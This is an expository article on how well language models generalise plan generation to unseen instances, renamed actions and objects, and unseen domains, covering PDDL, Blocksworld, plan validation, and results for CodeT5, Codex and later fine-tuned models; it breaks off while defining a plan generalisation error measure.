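# Out-of-distribution plan generalisation in language models: unseen instances, renamed actions and objects, and unseen domains

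## Planning problems, valid plans and how a language model is taught to plan

Out-of-distribution plan generalisation is the ability of a language model to write correct plans for problems that differ from those it was trained on. A language model is a neural network that continues text, and a plan here is a written list of actions that leads from a given starting situation to a given goal. The new problems can be unseen instances from a domain the model was trained on, the same problems with renamed actions and objects, or problems from a domain with different rules. Researchers take most of their test problems from automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence that goes back to the 1960s. A fairly simple program can check whether a plan for one of these problems works, but it couldn't do the same for a product launch plan.

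### States, actions and goals

Classical planning, the most basic kind, assumes that the starting situation is fully known, that every action has exactly one outcome, and that only these actions change the world. In *Position*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) define a classical planning problem by a finite set of states S, a starting state s₀, a set of goal states S_G, a set of actions A (only some of which apply in any one state), a function f that gives the state each action leads to, and a cost c for each action. A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from s₀ to a state in S_G, where each action is applicable in the state reached before it.

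Nobody writes out all the states, because there are far too many. The usual convention, which Chen, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *AI Planning*, set out, is to describe a state by the facts that hold in it and to treat every other fact as false. An action a then has preconditions pre(a), a set of facts it makes true, add(a), and a set it makes false, del(a). The action applies in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, and the next state is

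s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

Facts not mentioned in the action stay the same. Checking a plan only requires applying this rule once per action and then testing whether the final state satisfies the goal.

### PDDL, Blocksworld and Logistics

The standard notation for such problems is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which a committee drew up for a planning competition in 1998. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) explain in the manual, *PDDL*, that they wanted to express the "physics" of a domain and deliberately left out advice on how to solve problems in it. A PDDL description has two files. The domain file defines the types of object, the predicates (the kinds of fact that can hold) and the actions with their preconditions and effects. The instance file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. One domain file works with any number of instance files, so an experimenter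 can change the instance alone or change both the instance and the domain.

Blocksworld is the most common planning domain in work on language models. It has a table, some blocks and one hand that can hold one block at a time. A block is "clear" when nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it. *Plansformer* (Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues, 2022), an early attempt to train a language model on plans, gives the four actions as follows.

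| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up x | x on the table, x clear, hand empty | holding x | x on the table, x clear, hand empty |
| put-down x | holding x | x on the table, x clear, hand empty | holding x |
| stack x y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |
| unstack x y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |

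In PDDL, the stack action and a small instance look like this:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))

(define (problem three-blocks)
  (:domain blocksworld)
  (:objects A B C)
  (:init (on A B) (ontable B) (ontable C)
         (clear A) (clear C) (handempty))
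  (:goal (and (on C B) (on A C))))
```

In Logistics, the other recurring domain, trucks carry packages between locations within a city, and aeroplanes carry them between airports in different cities. Moving a package from a location away from its city's airport to the airport of another city takes six actions if the vehicles are already in place: load the truck, drive to the airport, unload, load the aeroplane, fly, unload. Plans get long quickly. *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Bohnet, Nova and colleagues, 2024) includes in its prompts a worked example that takes 21 actions to move three packages.

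### Checking a plan step by step

The three-block instance above comes from Bohnet and colleagues. It adds the fact that B is on the table, which their printed version omits and no step of the plan requires. A starts on top of B, C stands alone, and the goal is a tower with A on C and C on B. Their plan has six actions.

| Step | Action | Preconditions to check | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
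| 1 | unstack A B | A on B, A clear, hand empty: all true | holding A; B and C on the table and clear |
| 2 | put-down A | holding A: true | A, B and C on the table and clear; hand empty |
| 3 | pick-up C | C on the table, C clear, hand empty: all true | holding C; A and B on the table and clear |
| 4 | stack C B | holding C, B clear: both true | C on B; A and B on the table; A and C clear; hand empty |
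| 5 | pick-up A | A on the table, A clear, hand empty: all true | holding A; C on B; B on the table; C clear |
| 6 | stack A C | holding A, C clear: both true | A on C, C on B, B on the table; A clear; hand empty |

Every precondition holds at its step, and the last state contains both goal facts, so the plan is valid.

A shorter plan contains only the actions that build the goal: pick-up C, stack C B, pick-up A, stack A C. The first action is legal, but the second requires B to be clear. A is still on B, so the plan fails at step 2. A plan can also fail because it doesn't reach the goal, even if every action is legal. If the good plan stopped after its fourth action, A would be on the table and half the goal would be missing. Bohnet and colleagues count these two failures separately, along with a third, in which the model writes an action that the domain does not contain.

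A program called VAL usually does this checking. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, report that the organisers of the third International Planning Competition relied on it to check several thousand of the competitors' plans. VAL uses the definitions given above, so a plan is executable if each action's preconditions hold when that action is due, and valid if it is executable and ends in a state that satisfies the goal. VAL also gives advice on repairing flawed plans. *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models* (Silver, Dan and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an example from a newspaper-delivery domain, in which the output identifies the action that failed, the step, and the fact that would have to be true.

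Many experiments give the model a problem in English and get a plan back in English. The experimenters then have to translate the plan into PDDL, generally with sentence templates, before VAL can check it. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a widely used test suite, marks an answer as wrong if its program cannot extract a plan from it. The format of the answers can therefore account for a small part of a low score.

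### Classical planners

A classical planner is a program that finds plans by search. It works out which actions apply in the starting state and which states they lead to, then repeats this from those states until it reaches a goal state. Blind search is impractical on large instances, so most modern planners use a heuristic, an estimate of how far a given state is from a goal, to decide which state to explore next. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) describes the planner used to generate the training plans in several of the language-model experiments.

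A planner can calculate the heuristic from the PDDL files alone. One common method, as Chen and colleagues explain, is to solve an easier problem in which actions never make anything false. In Blocksworld, for example, the hand still counts as empty while it holds a block. The three-block instance then needs four actions (unstack A B, pick-up C, stack C B, stack A C) instead of six, so the estimate is four. Fast Downward's original heuristic instead breaks the task into a hierarchy of smaller ones, but it also uses only the problem description. If the estimate never exceeds the number of actions actually needed, the search algorithm A* returns a shortest plan. Greedy search follows the estimate alone and tends to find a plan sooner, though not necessarily a shortest one.

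This procedure doesn't depend on what names mean. The planner only checks whether two names are the same, so replacing "stack" with a random string throughout both files leaves the search problem unchanged. Valmeekam and colleagues note that, for a standard planner, their renamed domains are identical to the originals. A language model, however, was trained on ordinary text in which words like "block", "stack" and "truck" appear many times, and it may rely on what it learned there.

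The planner is also not tied to any one domain. It reads the domain file and searches for a plan, so it has no training set that a new problem could be near to or far from. Katz and colleagues describe the achievement of their field as software that can solve a planning problem it has never seen before, and a learned planner that generalised would have to do the same. This makes the classical planner the natural yardstick, though it doesn't solve every instance in practice. Planners are typically sound (they return only valid plans) and complete (they find a plan if one exists), but completeness doesn't limit how long the search takes. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave three strong planners thirty minutes for each of 360 hard instances, and the best of them solved 234, whether the names in the instances were meaningful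 or random strings.

### Valid plans, optimal plans and reference plans

An optimal plan is a valid plan with the lowest possible cost, which usually means the fewest actions. The six-action plan above is optimal because A has to move twice, first out of the way and later back, C has to move once, and each move takes two actions. Finding an optimal plan is generally much harder than finding a valid one. Katz and colleagues point out that any Blocksworld instance can be solved by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up, which takes at most four actions per block and no search. Finding the shortest plan, however, is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all instances. A high rate of valid plans in Blocksworld is therefore weaker evidence of planning ability than it may look, because a model could achieve it with one simple routine.

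A model's plans can be valid much more often than they are optimal. On Driverlog, a domain with drivers, trucks and packages, Pallagani and colleagues' model gave valid plans for 76.6% of the test instances and optimal ones for 52.6%. On Blocksworld, the figures were closer, at 90.0% and 88.4%.

Most instances have many valid plans, so a model can solve a problem with a plan that differs from a planner's reference plan. Scoring plans by their agreement with the reference can therefore reject valid plans, and it can also give credit to invalid ones. Valmeekam and colleagues give an example in which the goal is to put an orange block on a red one. The reference plan has four actions. GPT-4's plan had six because it first moved the red block from a blue block to the table, which was unnecessary. The validator correctly accepted this plan, although a test that required a match with the reference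 would have rejected it.

A worse error is to give an invalid plan a high score because its text resembles the reference plan. Pallagani and colleagues scored several models on textual overlap with the reference plans, using ROUGE-L, a measure designed for summaries. Codex, OpenAI's model for writing program code, got a recall of 0.72 out of 1, but only 0.15% of its plans were valid. A model can easily produce text that looks like a plan, but a single missing put-down action is enough to make the plan invalid.

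For this reason most experiments report the success rate, the share of test instances for which the model gives a valid plan. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) calls it the most used metric but notes that it does not show how far a failed plan was from working. A plan with one error at step 30 scores zero, as does incoherent text. Success rate is still the most reliable measure for comparing results across domains and across different names for actions and objects.

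### Two ways of teaching a model

Classical planners also supply the training data. For Blocksworld, Bohnet and colleagues wrote a generator that picks a random number of blocks, builds random start and goal arrangements, discards the pair if they are identical, and otherwise runs Fast Downward to find a plan. It can produce any number of solved instances, at least up to the size where the planner becomes slow.

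Fine-tuning trains a model that can already handle text or code further on these pairs, with the instance as input and the planner's plan as the output to reproduce. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, to make the planner's plan more probable. Pallagani and colleagues started from CodeT5, a model trained on program code. For each of four domains, they generated 18,000 plans, trained a separate version of the model on 14,400 of them and kept 3,600 for the test. Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 S on sets of roughly 4,000 to 28,000 instances, with optimal plans as the targets.

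For in-context learning, the experimenter writes a prompt containing solved examples, or "shots", followed by an unsolved instance. The model continues the pattern, and its weights do not change. Bohnet and colleagues used between one and 400 shots. Their one-shot Blocksworld prompt consists of a four-block instance, its eight-action plan, and a six-block instance with the plan left blank. The prompt does not state the preconditions of the actions, so the model must infer them from the example or have learned them in its original training.

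Other experimenters include more information in the prompt. Valmeekam and colleagues state the rules of Blocksworld in English before their one example, and Corrêa and colleagues supply the complete domain file and solved examples from two other domains. Such prompt choices can change the results a lot. When Bohnet and colleagues ran Gemini 1.5 Pro on PlanBench's three-block instances, with one example in the prompt, it solved 30% of them in PlanBench's English wording and 60% in PDDL. In-context results from different papers are therefore hard to compare directly, even when the domain is the same.

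Fine-tuning trains the model on far more examples than prompting does, and what the model learns stays in its weights, so the prompt needs no examples. However, it requires thousands of solved instances and access to the weights, and the resulting model is shaped by the sizes, names and rules in those instances. A prompt with examples takes little effort to write or change, and it works on models whose weights are not public. But its effect lasts only as long as the prompt, and the examples have to fit into the text the model can read at once.

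Neither procedure gives the model a search algorithm or a validator. In the basic set-up, the model writes the plan in one pass, from first action to last, and has to keep track of where every block or package is without a program to check each move. Corrêa and colleagues note that planning with a language model does not guarantee soundness or completeness. Experimenters therefore have to test whether a high success rate on one collection of instances carries over to larger instances, other names or another domain.

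## The three kinds of plan generalisation, and why unseen instances come first

Whether a model's success carries over to new problems depends on how those problems differ from the ones it learned from. Bohnet and colleagues distinguish three cases: unseen instances of the same environment (their word for a domain), renamed actions and objects, and environments that are new to the model. They study only unseen instances, which they place "at the core of the desired capability". Other researchers define the categories differently, so the same kind of problem can count as a test of generalisation in one paper and as part of an ordinary test set in another.

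### Competing definitions

In *Understanding the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Automated Planning*, Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues (2023) also use three tasks: longer plans, random object names and unseen domains. They introduced these tasks because they thought the existing definition of plan generalisation was too narrow to cover everything that can happen when a language model plans.

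Their list resembles the one from Bohnet and colleagues, but it measures size differently. Pallagani and colleagues choose problems whose plans are longer or shorter than any in the training data, whereas Bohnet and colleagues count objects, for example training on three to seven blocks and testing on eight to twenty. Plan length can increase without the number of objects increasing, and vice versa. The shortest plan for a three-block instance may have two actions or as many as eight, and a ten-block instance needs only two if a single block is out of place.

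The renaming tasks differ too. Pallagani and colleagues rename only the objects, so words like "stack" and "clear" stay as they were in training. This is probably the milder change, since a name like "b4" carries little meaning, but it still hurt their fine-tuned model's performance.

They also don't count ordinary unseen instances as a test of generalisation. Their main test set has 3,600 problems per domain, none of which appear in the training data, though the distribution of plan lengths is the same. They treat the score on this set as a measure of plan generation. Bohnet and colleagues put new instances of a familiar size and larger instances in the same category.

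In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) use "plan generalization" in a much narrower sense. They start from a fixed program, possibly with loops and conditions, that solves a restricted class of Blocksworld instances. A simple program might take the top block off a tower and put it on the table until no tower remains. The prompt gives the rules, one instance with the program's plan for it, and a new instance that the same program could solve. The model is supposed to recognise the pattern in the example plan and apply it to the new instance.

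When a common program lay behind the example and the test, GPT-3 solved 33 of 500 problems (6.6%), a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions solved 49 of 500 (9.8%), and the open model BLOOM solved 11 of 100 (11%). Their success rates on the benchmark's ordinary planning problems were lower, at 1%, 6.8% and 1.6%. The difference doesn't prove that the models found the common program, because the restricted instances may be easier and the validator accepts any valid plan. All three models date from 2022 or earlier.

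The confusion over terms extends beyond planning. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems in which a language model acts through tools such as a web browser. In the work it covers, one study claims generalisability for handling objects in various indoor settings, another for similar tasks indoors and outdoors, and another for quite different web tasks in travel and shopping. The survey proposes a standard hierarchy of domains and tasks in which every such claim would have a place. The confusion is easier to avoid in planning, because a domain file states exactly which rules apply.

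### One instance under each change

In the three-block instance from the previous section, A starts on B, and C starts alone. The goal is to have A on C and C on B. The table shows how each kind of change alters the instance.

| Change | Example of a test problem | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen instance, same size | C starts on A, and B stands alone; the goal is B on C | Rules, names, number of blocks |
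| Unseen instance, larger | Eight blocks start in two towers; the goal is a single tower | Rules, names of actions and facts |
| Renamed objects | A, B and C become 7, 2 and 9 | Rules, names of actions and facts, structure of the problem |
| Renamed actions | pick-up, put-down, stack and unstack become k1, k2, k3 and k4 | Rules, structure of the problem |
| Unseen domain | A truck has to carry a package to another location | PDDL notation, definition of a valid plan |

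After a renaming, the old plan still works once each old name is replaced with the new one. With the new action names in the table, the six-action plan becomes k4 A B, k2 A, k1 C, k3 C B, k1 A, k3 A C, and every precondition still holds. In a larger instance, the old plan no longer works, but the method behind it (clear the blocks out of the way, then build from the bottom) still applies. In Logistics, neither the plan nor the method helps.

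An unseen domain can be closer to Blocksworld than Logistics is. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) analyses a version of Blocksworld with no hand and only one action, which moves a clear block from one place to another. In this version, the same three-block instance takes three moves instead of six actions. The paper also considers tables with limited room. If the table has room for only two blocks, the three-block instance has no solution, because B becomes clear only when A sits on C, and then C can't move onto B. The blocks and words are the same, and only one rule has changed. By the definition used here this is a different domain, so "unseen domain" covers anything from a single altered precondition to a new world.

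### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

Chen and colleagues formalise generalisation in planning as a triple ⟨D, T_train, T_test⟩, where D is a domain, T_train is a finite set of training tasks from D, and T_test is a possibly infinite set of test tasks from D. A learner takes D and T_train and produces what they call a knowledge artifact. A planner then takes this artifact and a task from T_test and returns a plan. When researchers fine-tune a language model, the artifact is the new set of weights. In-context learning produces no such artifact, and the closest equivalent is the prompt.

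Chen and colleagues call this an out-of-distribution task because the test problems may contain any number of objects. But their triple doesn't include a distribution, which is needed to tell in-distribution instances from out-of-distribution ones. Suppose a generator draws training instances from a distribution p, for example by picking a number of blocks from three to seven with equal probability and then arranging them at random. An unseen instance from D can then be either in-distribution or out-of-distribution. A new draw from p is in-distribution even if it never appeared in training, while an instance with eight blocks is out-of-distribution because it has probability zero under p.

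Renaming replaces D with a domain D′ whose actions and facts correspond one-to-one with those in D. The distribution of problems, as structures of states and actions, stays the same, but the distribution of the text the language model reads changes. With an unseen domain, both the text and the structure change, and the experiment no longer fits the triple because the test tasks don't come from D.

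Small differences in wording affected two early models, GPT-3 and BLOOM, even when the names and the correct plan stayed the same. Valmeekam and colleagues gave the models a solved instance and then the same instance with its goal facts in a different order, so the models only had to repeat the plan they had just read. GPT-3 succeeded on 460 of 600 instances and BLOOM on 21 of 100. In a variant, the example stated only part of the goal and the test problem stated all of it. The old plan was still correct, but GPT-3 succeeded on only 122 of 600 instances.

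"Unseen" here means absent from the data the experimenter controls. Researchers know which instances they used for fine-tuning or put in the prompt, but they usually don't know what was in the pretraining text. Slaney and Thiébaux note in *Blocks World* that Blocksworld has been the most common example in the planning literature since the 1960s, so a model's pretraining text very likely included it. Calling Blocksworld an unseen domain can therefore only mean that it was left out of the fine-tuning data or the examples.

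### How new is an unseen instance?

An instance can be absent from the training data and still be almost a copy of something in it. Blocksworld instances are easy to count. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways: all on the table (one arrangement), a tower of two beside a single block (six), or a tower of three (six). For n blocks, the number of arrangements is the number of ways to divide n objects into ordered lists, given in entry A000262 of the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. A problem is a start and a different goal, so if there are a arrangements, there are a(a − 1) problems. The last column counts two problems as one if swapping the names of the blocks turns one into the other.

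| Blocks | Arrangements | Problems | Problems, ignoring block names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 156 | 26 |
| 4 | 73 | 5,256 | 223 |
| 5 | 501 | 250,500 | 2,104 |
| 6 | 4,051 | 16,406,550 | 22,949 |
| 7 | 37,633 | 1,416,205,056 | 282,235 |

Bohnet and colleagues generated 40,000 samples for their set of three to seven blocks and ended up with about 28,000 different problems. They remark that the simpler combinations run out, and the counts in the table show why. With the number of blocks chosen uniformly, about 8,000 samples go to three-block problems, of which only 156 exist, and another 8,000 to four-block problems, of which there are 5,256. If every arrangement is equally likely, the samples should include all the three-block problems and roughly 4,100 of the four-block ones. Adding the larger sizes gives a total of about 28,100, close to what they report.

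They then split the problems at random into 25,500 for training and 2,500 for validation. On the same assumption, the training set contains about nine tenths of all possible three-block problems and about seven tenths of the four-block ones. No problem appears in both sets, but many validation problems are training problems with the blocks relabelled. That should be true of practically every validation problem with three or four blocks, about 97% of those with five, about a quarter of those with six and 3% of those with seven, or around half of the validation set overall.

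This estimate is rough because the generator may produce some arrangements more often than others, which would probably make the overlap larger. Slaney and Thiébaux wrote a separate program to draw Blocksworld states with equal probability. Removing duplicates, as Pallagani and colleagues also did, doesn't solve the problem unless the check ignores block names.

To solve a relabelled copy, a language model has to match the new blocks to the old ones and substitute the names correctly throughout the plan. This is not entirely trivial, but it requires no planning, so a high score on small in-distribution instances is weak evidence that a model can plan.

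Larger instances are a better test. Eight blocks can be arranged in 394,353 ways, which gives more than 150 billion problems, and none of these is a relabelled version of a problem with seven blocks or fewer. Some are still easy, since an eight-block instance in which only three blocks have to move is close to a three-block one, but no model can solve a random selection of them by recalling plans.

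### The case for starting with unseen instances

Bohnet and colleagues give almost no argument for calling unseen instances the core of the capability. A reasonable one is that most older work on learning to plan has also aimed to generalise to unseen instances. Chen and colleagues describe the search for generalised plans, which are single procedures that solve every instance of a domain or of some class within it. They report that almost all of this work tests on problems with more objects than the training problems had.

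Such a procedure is valuable because it avoids the new search that a classical planner runs for every instance. Chen and colleagues judge generalised plans partly by the share of relevant tasks they can solve and by how much work it takes to apply them to a new task. A company whose delivery rules stay the same while its packages change every morning needs such a procedure. A model that handles only the sizes it was trained on would be of little use to the company, because someone would have to solve thousands of larger instances with a planner before the model could handle that size.

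Unseen instances are also convenient for experiments. A generator can add one block at a time, so the experimenter can find the size at which the success rate starts to fall and examine what goes wrong there. Slaney and Thiébaux defend Blocksworld research on similar grounds, conceding that the domain has little direct practical significance but arguing that artificial domains provide clear problems for systematic experiments.

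The better argument, I think it fair to say on the evidence above, concerns what a failure means.

Every test of renaming or of an unseen domain also uses new instances, so its results are hard to interpret without the model's success rate on new instances with the original names and rules. For example, if a model fails on a ten-block instance with renamed actions, the cause could be the names, the size or both. If it also fails on a ten-block instance with the original names and rules, an unfamiliar word or rule can't be the cause of that failure.

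### The case against

The trouble with Blocksworld is that a simple trick solves all of it. Unstacking everything and then building the goal towers is one such trick, and Gupta and Nau give a better one that is hardly more complicated. It treats a block as finished when the block and everything beneath it are already where the goal requires, and it repeats these steps until the goal holds:

1. If a clear, unfinished block can go straight onto a finished block where it belongs, move it there.
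2. Otherwise, if a clear, unfinished block belongs on the table, or the goal doesn't say what it should sit on, move it to the table.
3. Otherwise, move any clear, unfinished block that sits on another block to the table.

In the three-block instance, A can't go onto C yet because C still has to move, and C can't go onto B because A is in the way. Neither block's final position is on the table, so step 3 puts A there. Step 1 then moves C onto B and A onto C, which gives the optimal plan. In general, the plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one. Only step 3 can add an unnecessary move, and Gupta and Nau show that finding shortest plans is hard only because it is hard to choose the right block at that step. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, report that a program of this kind can handle ten thousand blocks in a second.

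A model that had learned this routine would produce valid plans for unseen instances of every size, even if it could not plan in any other domain. Requiring optimal plans would make the test harder, but Bohnet and colleagues count any valid plan as a success. Logistics also has an easy routine, delivering the packages one at a time.

Defenders of the core test can reply that the routine is itself a generalised plan, so a model that learned it from examples would have done what researchers in that tradition hoped for. This is true. The disagreement is over whether a model should acquire a method for a given domain or work one out from the rules, as a classical planner does with any domain file. Chen and colleagues say the main advantage of planning languages is that the user writes down a model of the problem and doesn't have to write a solver.

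The table with limited room separates the two abilities. Gupta and Nau note that it requires different algorithms, although valid plans remain easy to find. A classical planner would search under the new rule, while a model that had learned only the old routine would presumably keep putting blocks on a full table.

There is also direct evidence that a model can do well on unseen instances without being able to plan in unseen domains. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on 40,000 examples from ten competition domains, gave valid plans for 82.9% of problems in those domains and for none in two domains it had not trained on. The model is small and was tested on only two new domains, so the result doesn't rule out that other training would carry over. But a high score in the training domains is not enough to infer that a model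 can plan in new ones.

It therefore makes sense to test unseen instances first, particularly if they are larger than the training instances. A failure on them is serious, because the domain and the names of its actions and objects are the same as in training. A success is harder to interpret. Generalising to unseen instances can be called the core of planning ability only if the ability in question is planning within one domain.

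## CodeT5 and Codex in 2023: an early test of all three kinds

In 2023, Pallagani and colleagues tested both CodeT5 and Codex on longer plans, new object names and unseen domains. They fine-tuned CodeT5 and gave Codex solved examples in its prompt, so the experiment is also an early comparison of fine-tuning and in-context learning. Both models are long out of date, and two of the three tests were very small. The renaming test was larger and gave a clear result for CodeT5.

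### Six domains and the ordinary success rates

The six domains come from the International Planning Competition. The researchers rated their difficulty by the number of possible states and the number of actions available in each. Blocksworld and Ferry (a boat carries cars between locations) count as easy, Miconic (a lift takes passengers between floors) and Tower of Hanoi as medium, and Grippers (robots carry balls between rooms) and Driverlog as hard. As in their earlier *Plansformer* experiment, they generated 18,000 problems per domain and held out 3,600 of them for testing.

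CodeT5 has 220 million parameters and could read only 512 tokens, or word pieces, at once, so the researchers rewrote the PDDL files in a compact form, which was about 40% shorter in the Ferry domain. They prompted code-davinci-02, a version of OpenAI's Codex, with the full PDDL files, either alone or with a few solved problems from the same domain. The table gives the percentage of valid plans on the ordinary test problems.

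| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 before fine-tuning | 2.70 | 0.60 | 0 |
| CodeT5 after fine-tuning | 97.57 | 92.46 | 89.54 |
| code-davinci, no examples | 17.42 | 11.77 | 4.38 |
| code-davinci, a few examples | 23.52 | 17.48 | 11.89 |

Fine-tuning clearly worked better here. The comparison isn't clean, though, because CodeT5 learned from 14,400 problems per domain and code-davinci from a handful, and the two models received the problems in different formats. The choice of model mattered too. T5, a model of the same size pretrained on ordinary text instead of program code, solved at most about 1% of the problems after fine-tuning. This is hard to reconcile with *Plansformer*, in which Pallagani and colleagues had reported 32% for a fine-tuned T5 on Blocksworld, one of the two easy domains.

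CodeT5's own scores also warrant caution. The Blocksworld problems in *Plansformer* had two to five blocks, and only 2,356 such problems exist, ignoring block names. If the 2023 experiment used the same range, nearly every Blocksworld test problem was a training problem with the blocks relabelled.

### Longer plans

To test plan length, the researchers chose thirty problems, ten per difficulty class, with plan lengths outside the training range. The average degree of correctness, which is the share of a problem's goals that the plan achieves, was 0.46 for CodeT5 and 0.04 for code-davinci. Neither model wrote an optimal plan. Code-davinci wrote one valid plan, a short one in a hard domain. At its ordinary success rates, it would have solved about five of the thirty problems.

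We can't work out from CodeT5's average of 0.46 how many of its plans worked. Nearly half could have been perfect and the rest useless, or every plan could have achieved about half its goals without any being valid.

An earlier test in *Plansformer* is easier to interpret. Pallagani and colleagues fine-tuned CodeT5 on all 162 possible Blocksworld problems with two or three blocks, then tested it on 100 problems with four or five. Average plan length rose from four actions in the training problems to ten in the test problems, and 64% of the model's plans were valid. Their main Blocksworld model, whose 14,400 training problems included the larger sizes, reached 87% on the same test. Some of that gap may be due to the tiny training set rather than the extra blocks, but the result shows that a small fine-tuned model could solve problems somewhat larger than any it had trained on.

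The difficulty remains with a much larger model. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) loosely followed the Plansformer recipe with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. After training on optimal plans for three to five blocks, the model solved nearly all new problems of those sizes. With more blocks its success rate fell steeply, and it reached the goal in 59% of problems with six blocks, 31% with seven, 14% with eight and 6% with ten. These figures are averages over three training runs, whose results differed widely.

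### New names for the objects

The renaming test changed only the names of objects (the Mystery Blocksworld experiments also rename actions and predicates). Pallagani and colleagues tried three naming schemes: single digits, two-character combinations of letters and digits that did not occur in training, and three-letter names. The table shows the percentage of CodeT5's plans that were valid.

| Object names | Easy | Medium | Hard |
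|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 97.57 | 92.46 | 89.54 |
| Two characters, such as k4 | 66.01 | 61.98 | 55.17 |
| One digit, such as 7 | 47.12 | 42.74 | 39.58 |
| Three letters, such as kqz | 11.82 | 4.92 | 0.17 |
| Any of these schemes, with a symbol table | 97.52 | 92.46 | 89.12 |

The two-character names resemble those the problem generators normally produce, and they harmed performance the least. With three-letter names, the researchers found that the model confused objects with actions. This is plausible, since action names also consist of letters.

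The symbol table in the last row pairs each new name with a name from the training data. For example, if a problem has two blocks called kqz and wfe, the table pairs kqz with b1 and wfe with b2, and a program replaces the names before the model reads the problem. If the model writes "unstack b1 b2", the program changes it back to "unstack kqz wfe". With the table, CodeT5's success rates returned almost exactly to their ordinary level under all three schemes.

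This shows that the drop in performance came from the vocabulary and not from the structure of the problems, which renaming leaves unchanged. The recovery is expected, because the table turns every renamed problem back into an ordinary one, but it is useful as a control that rules out other explanations for the drop.

Names can carry information about an object's type. The compact format in *Plansformer* omits the list of objects and their types. In Driverlog, a driver and a package may both appear only in facts such as "at driver1 s3" and "at package1 s3", so the model may be unable to tell which is which once the names are random. If the 2023 experiment used the same format, renaming removed this information in some domains, and the symbol table restored it. This can't explain the whole result, because every object in Blocksworld is a block. With three-letter names, CodeT5 averaged 11.82%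 across the two easy domains, Blocksworld and Ferry, so it solved at most 24% of the Blocksworld problems.

CodeT5 had therefore learned to treat the names in its training data as more or less interchangeable, but not names outside that set. Its original training evidently didn't stop new names from hurting its performance, even though one exercise hid every occurrence of a name in a piece of program code and had the model restore it. The researchers credit this exercise for part of the model's success at planning.

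A symbol table is an easy and exact fix for renaming, but the generalisation comes from the program that applies it, not from the model. The table also needs enough familiar names. A model trained only on b1 to b5 has no familiar name for a sixth block, so the table can't help with larger instances.

The alternative is to train a model to ignore names. In *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning*, Fritzsche, Gestrin and Seipp (2025) point out that eight objects of one type can receive eight names in 8! = 40,320 ways without changing the problem. Their method shows a model two copies of each problem with different names and penalises differences in how it processes them. They trained small models from scratch with this method, and also changed the architecture so that the order of the facts has no effect. These models solved some larger problems in three of four domains,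 where an earlier planning model with randomised names solved almost none. In Logistics they solved no larger problems, so learning to ignore names isn't enough by itself for a model to generalise to larger problems.

Chiari, Putelli and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Planning Through LLMs* that a model should write the same plan whether a block is called BlockA or BlockY. CodeT5 failed by that standard, but it still solved more than half of the problems with two-character names in every difficulty class. Their review is therefore too harsh on those results when it describes CodeT5 as solving only a small portion of the problems in the renaming and size tests.

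The figures for code-davinci are much less useful. The paper reports success rates of 23.52%, 17.48% and 11.89% under all three naming schemes, with and without the symbol table, exactly the same as with the original names. The shares of optimal plans are identical too. For CodeT5, identical figures with the table make sense, because the table restores the same input each time. Without the table, code-davinci would have read different text under each scheme, and its settings allowed some randomness in the answers. If it attempted all 7,200 test problems in a class, agreement to two decimals means it solved practically the same number every time. Perhaps the earlier scores were carried over, or some step restored the names before the model read them. Pallagani and colleagues conclude that renaming does not affect the prompted model, but these figures are too weak to support this, particularly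 since merely reordering the goal facts had affected GPT-3 in the tests by Valmeekam and colleagues.

### Unseen domains

For the last test, the researchers chose three new domains: Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches), Depots (moving crates with trucks and hoists) and Satellite (taking images from orbit). They created ten problems in each. Neither model wrote a valid plan.

CodeT5 mixed up the actions and objects of the new domain with those from its training, while code-davinci wrote relevant actions in plans that didn't work. The paper illustrates this with a problem from Logistics, which is not one of the three test domains. The correct plan moves two packages with an aeroplane in six actions. CodeT5's answer includes "fly-airplane truck0 s0 s1 driver0", which applies a Logistics action to a truck, two locations and a driver from Driverlog. Code-davinci used the right kinds of objects,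 but it drove a truck from one city to another, which the rules of Logistics don't allow.

CodeT5's fall from around 90% to zero is clear even with only thirty problems. *Plansformer*, by Pallagani and colleagues, also found that a model trained on one domain gave no valid plans in the others. Further fine-tuning on 2,000 problems from the new domain brought a Blocksworld model to about half the success rate of a model trained fully on that domain. The model could therefore learn a new domain, but it needed many solved problems. The ten-domain model in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* also gave no valid plans in domains it had not been trained on.

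The result is weaker evidence about code-davinci, which had solved only 4.38% of the hard problems when it had no examples. A model with that success rate has roughly a one-in-four chance of solving none of thirty problems. Its prompt also contained an example chosen at random from one of the six original domains. This example showed what a plan looks like, but its actions followed another domain's rules and may have misled the model. The experiment therefore can't show how code-davinci would have done with a solved example from the new domain.

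### The plan generalisation error

Pallagani and colleagues also proposed a measure of their own, the plan generalisation error:

E_pg = (1/N) Σ H(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) / |A|.

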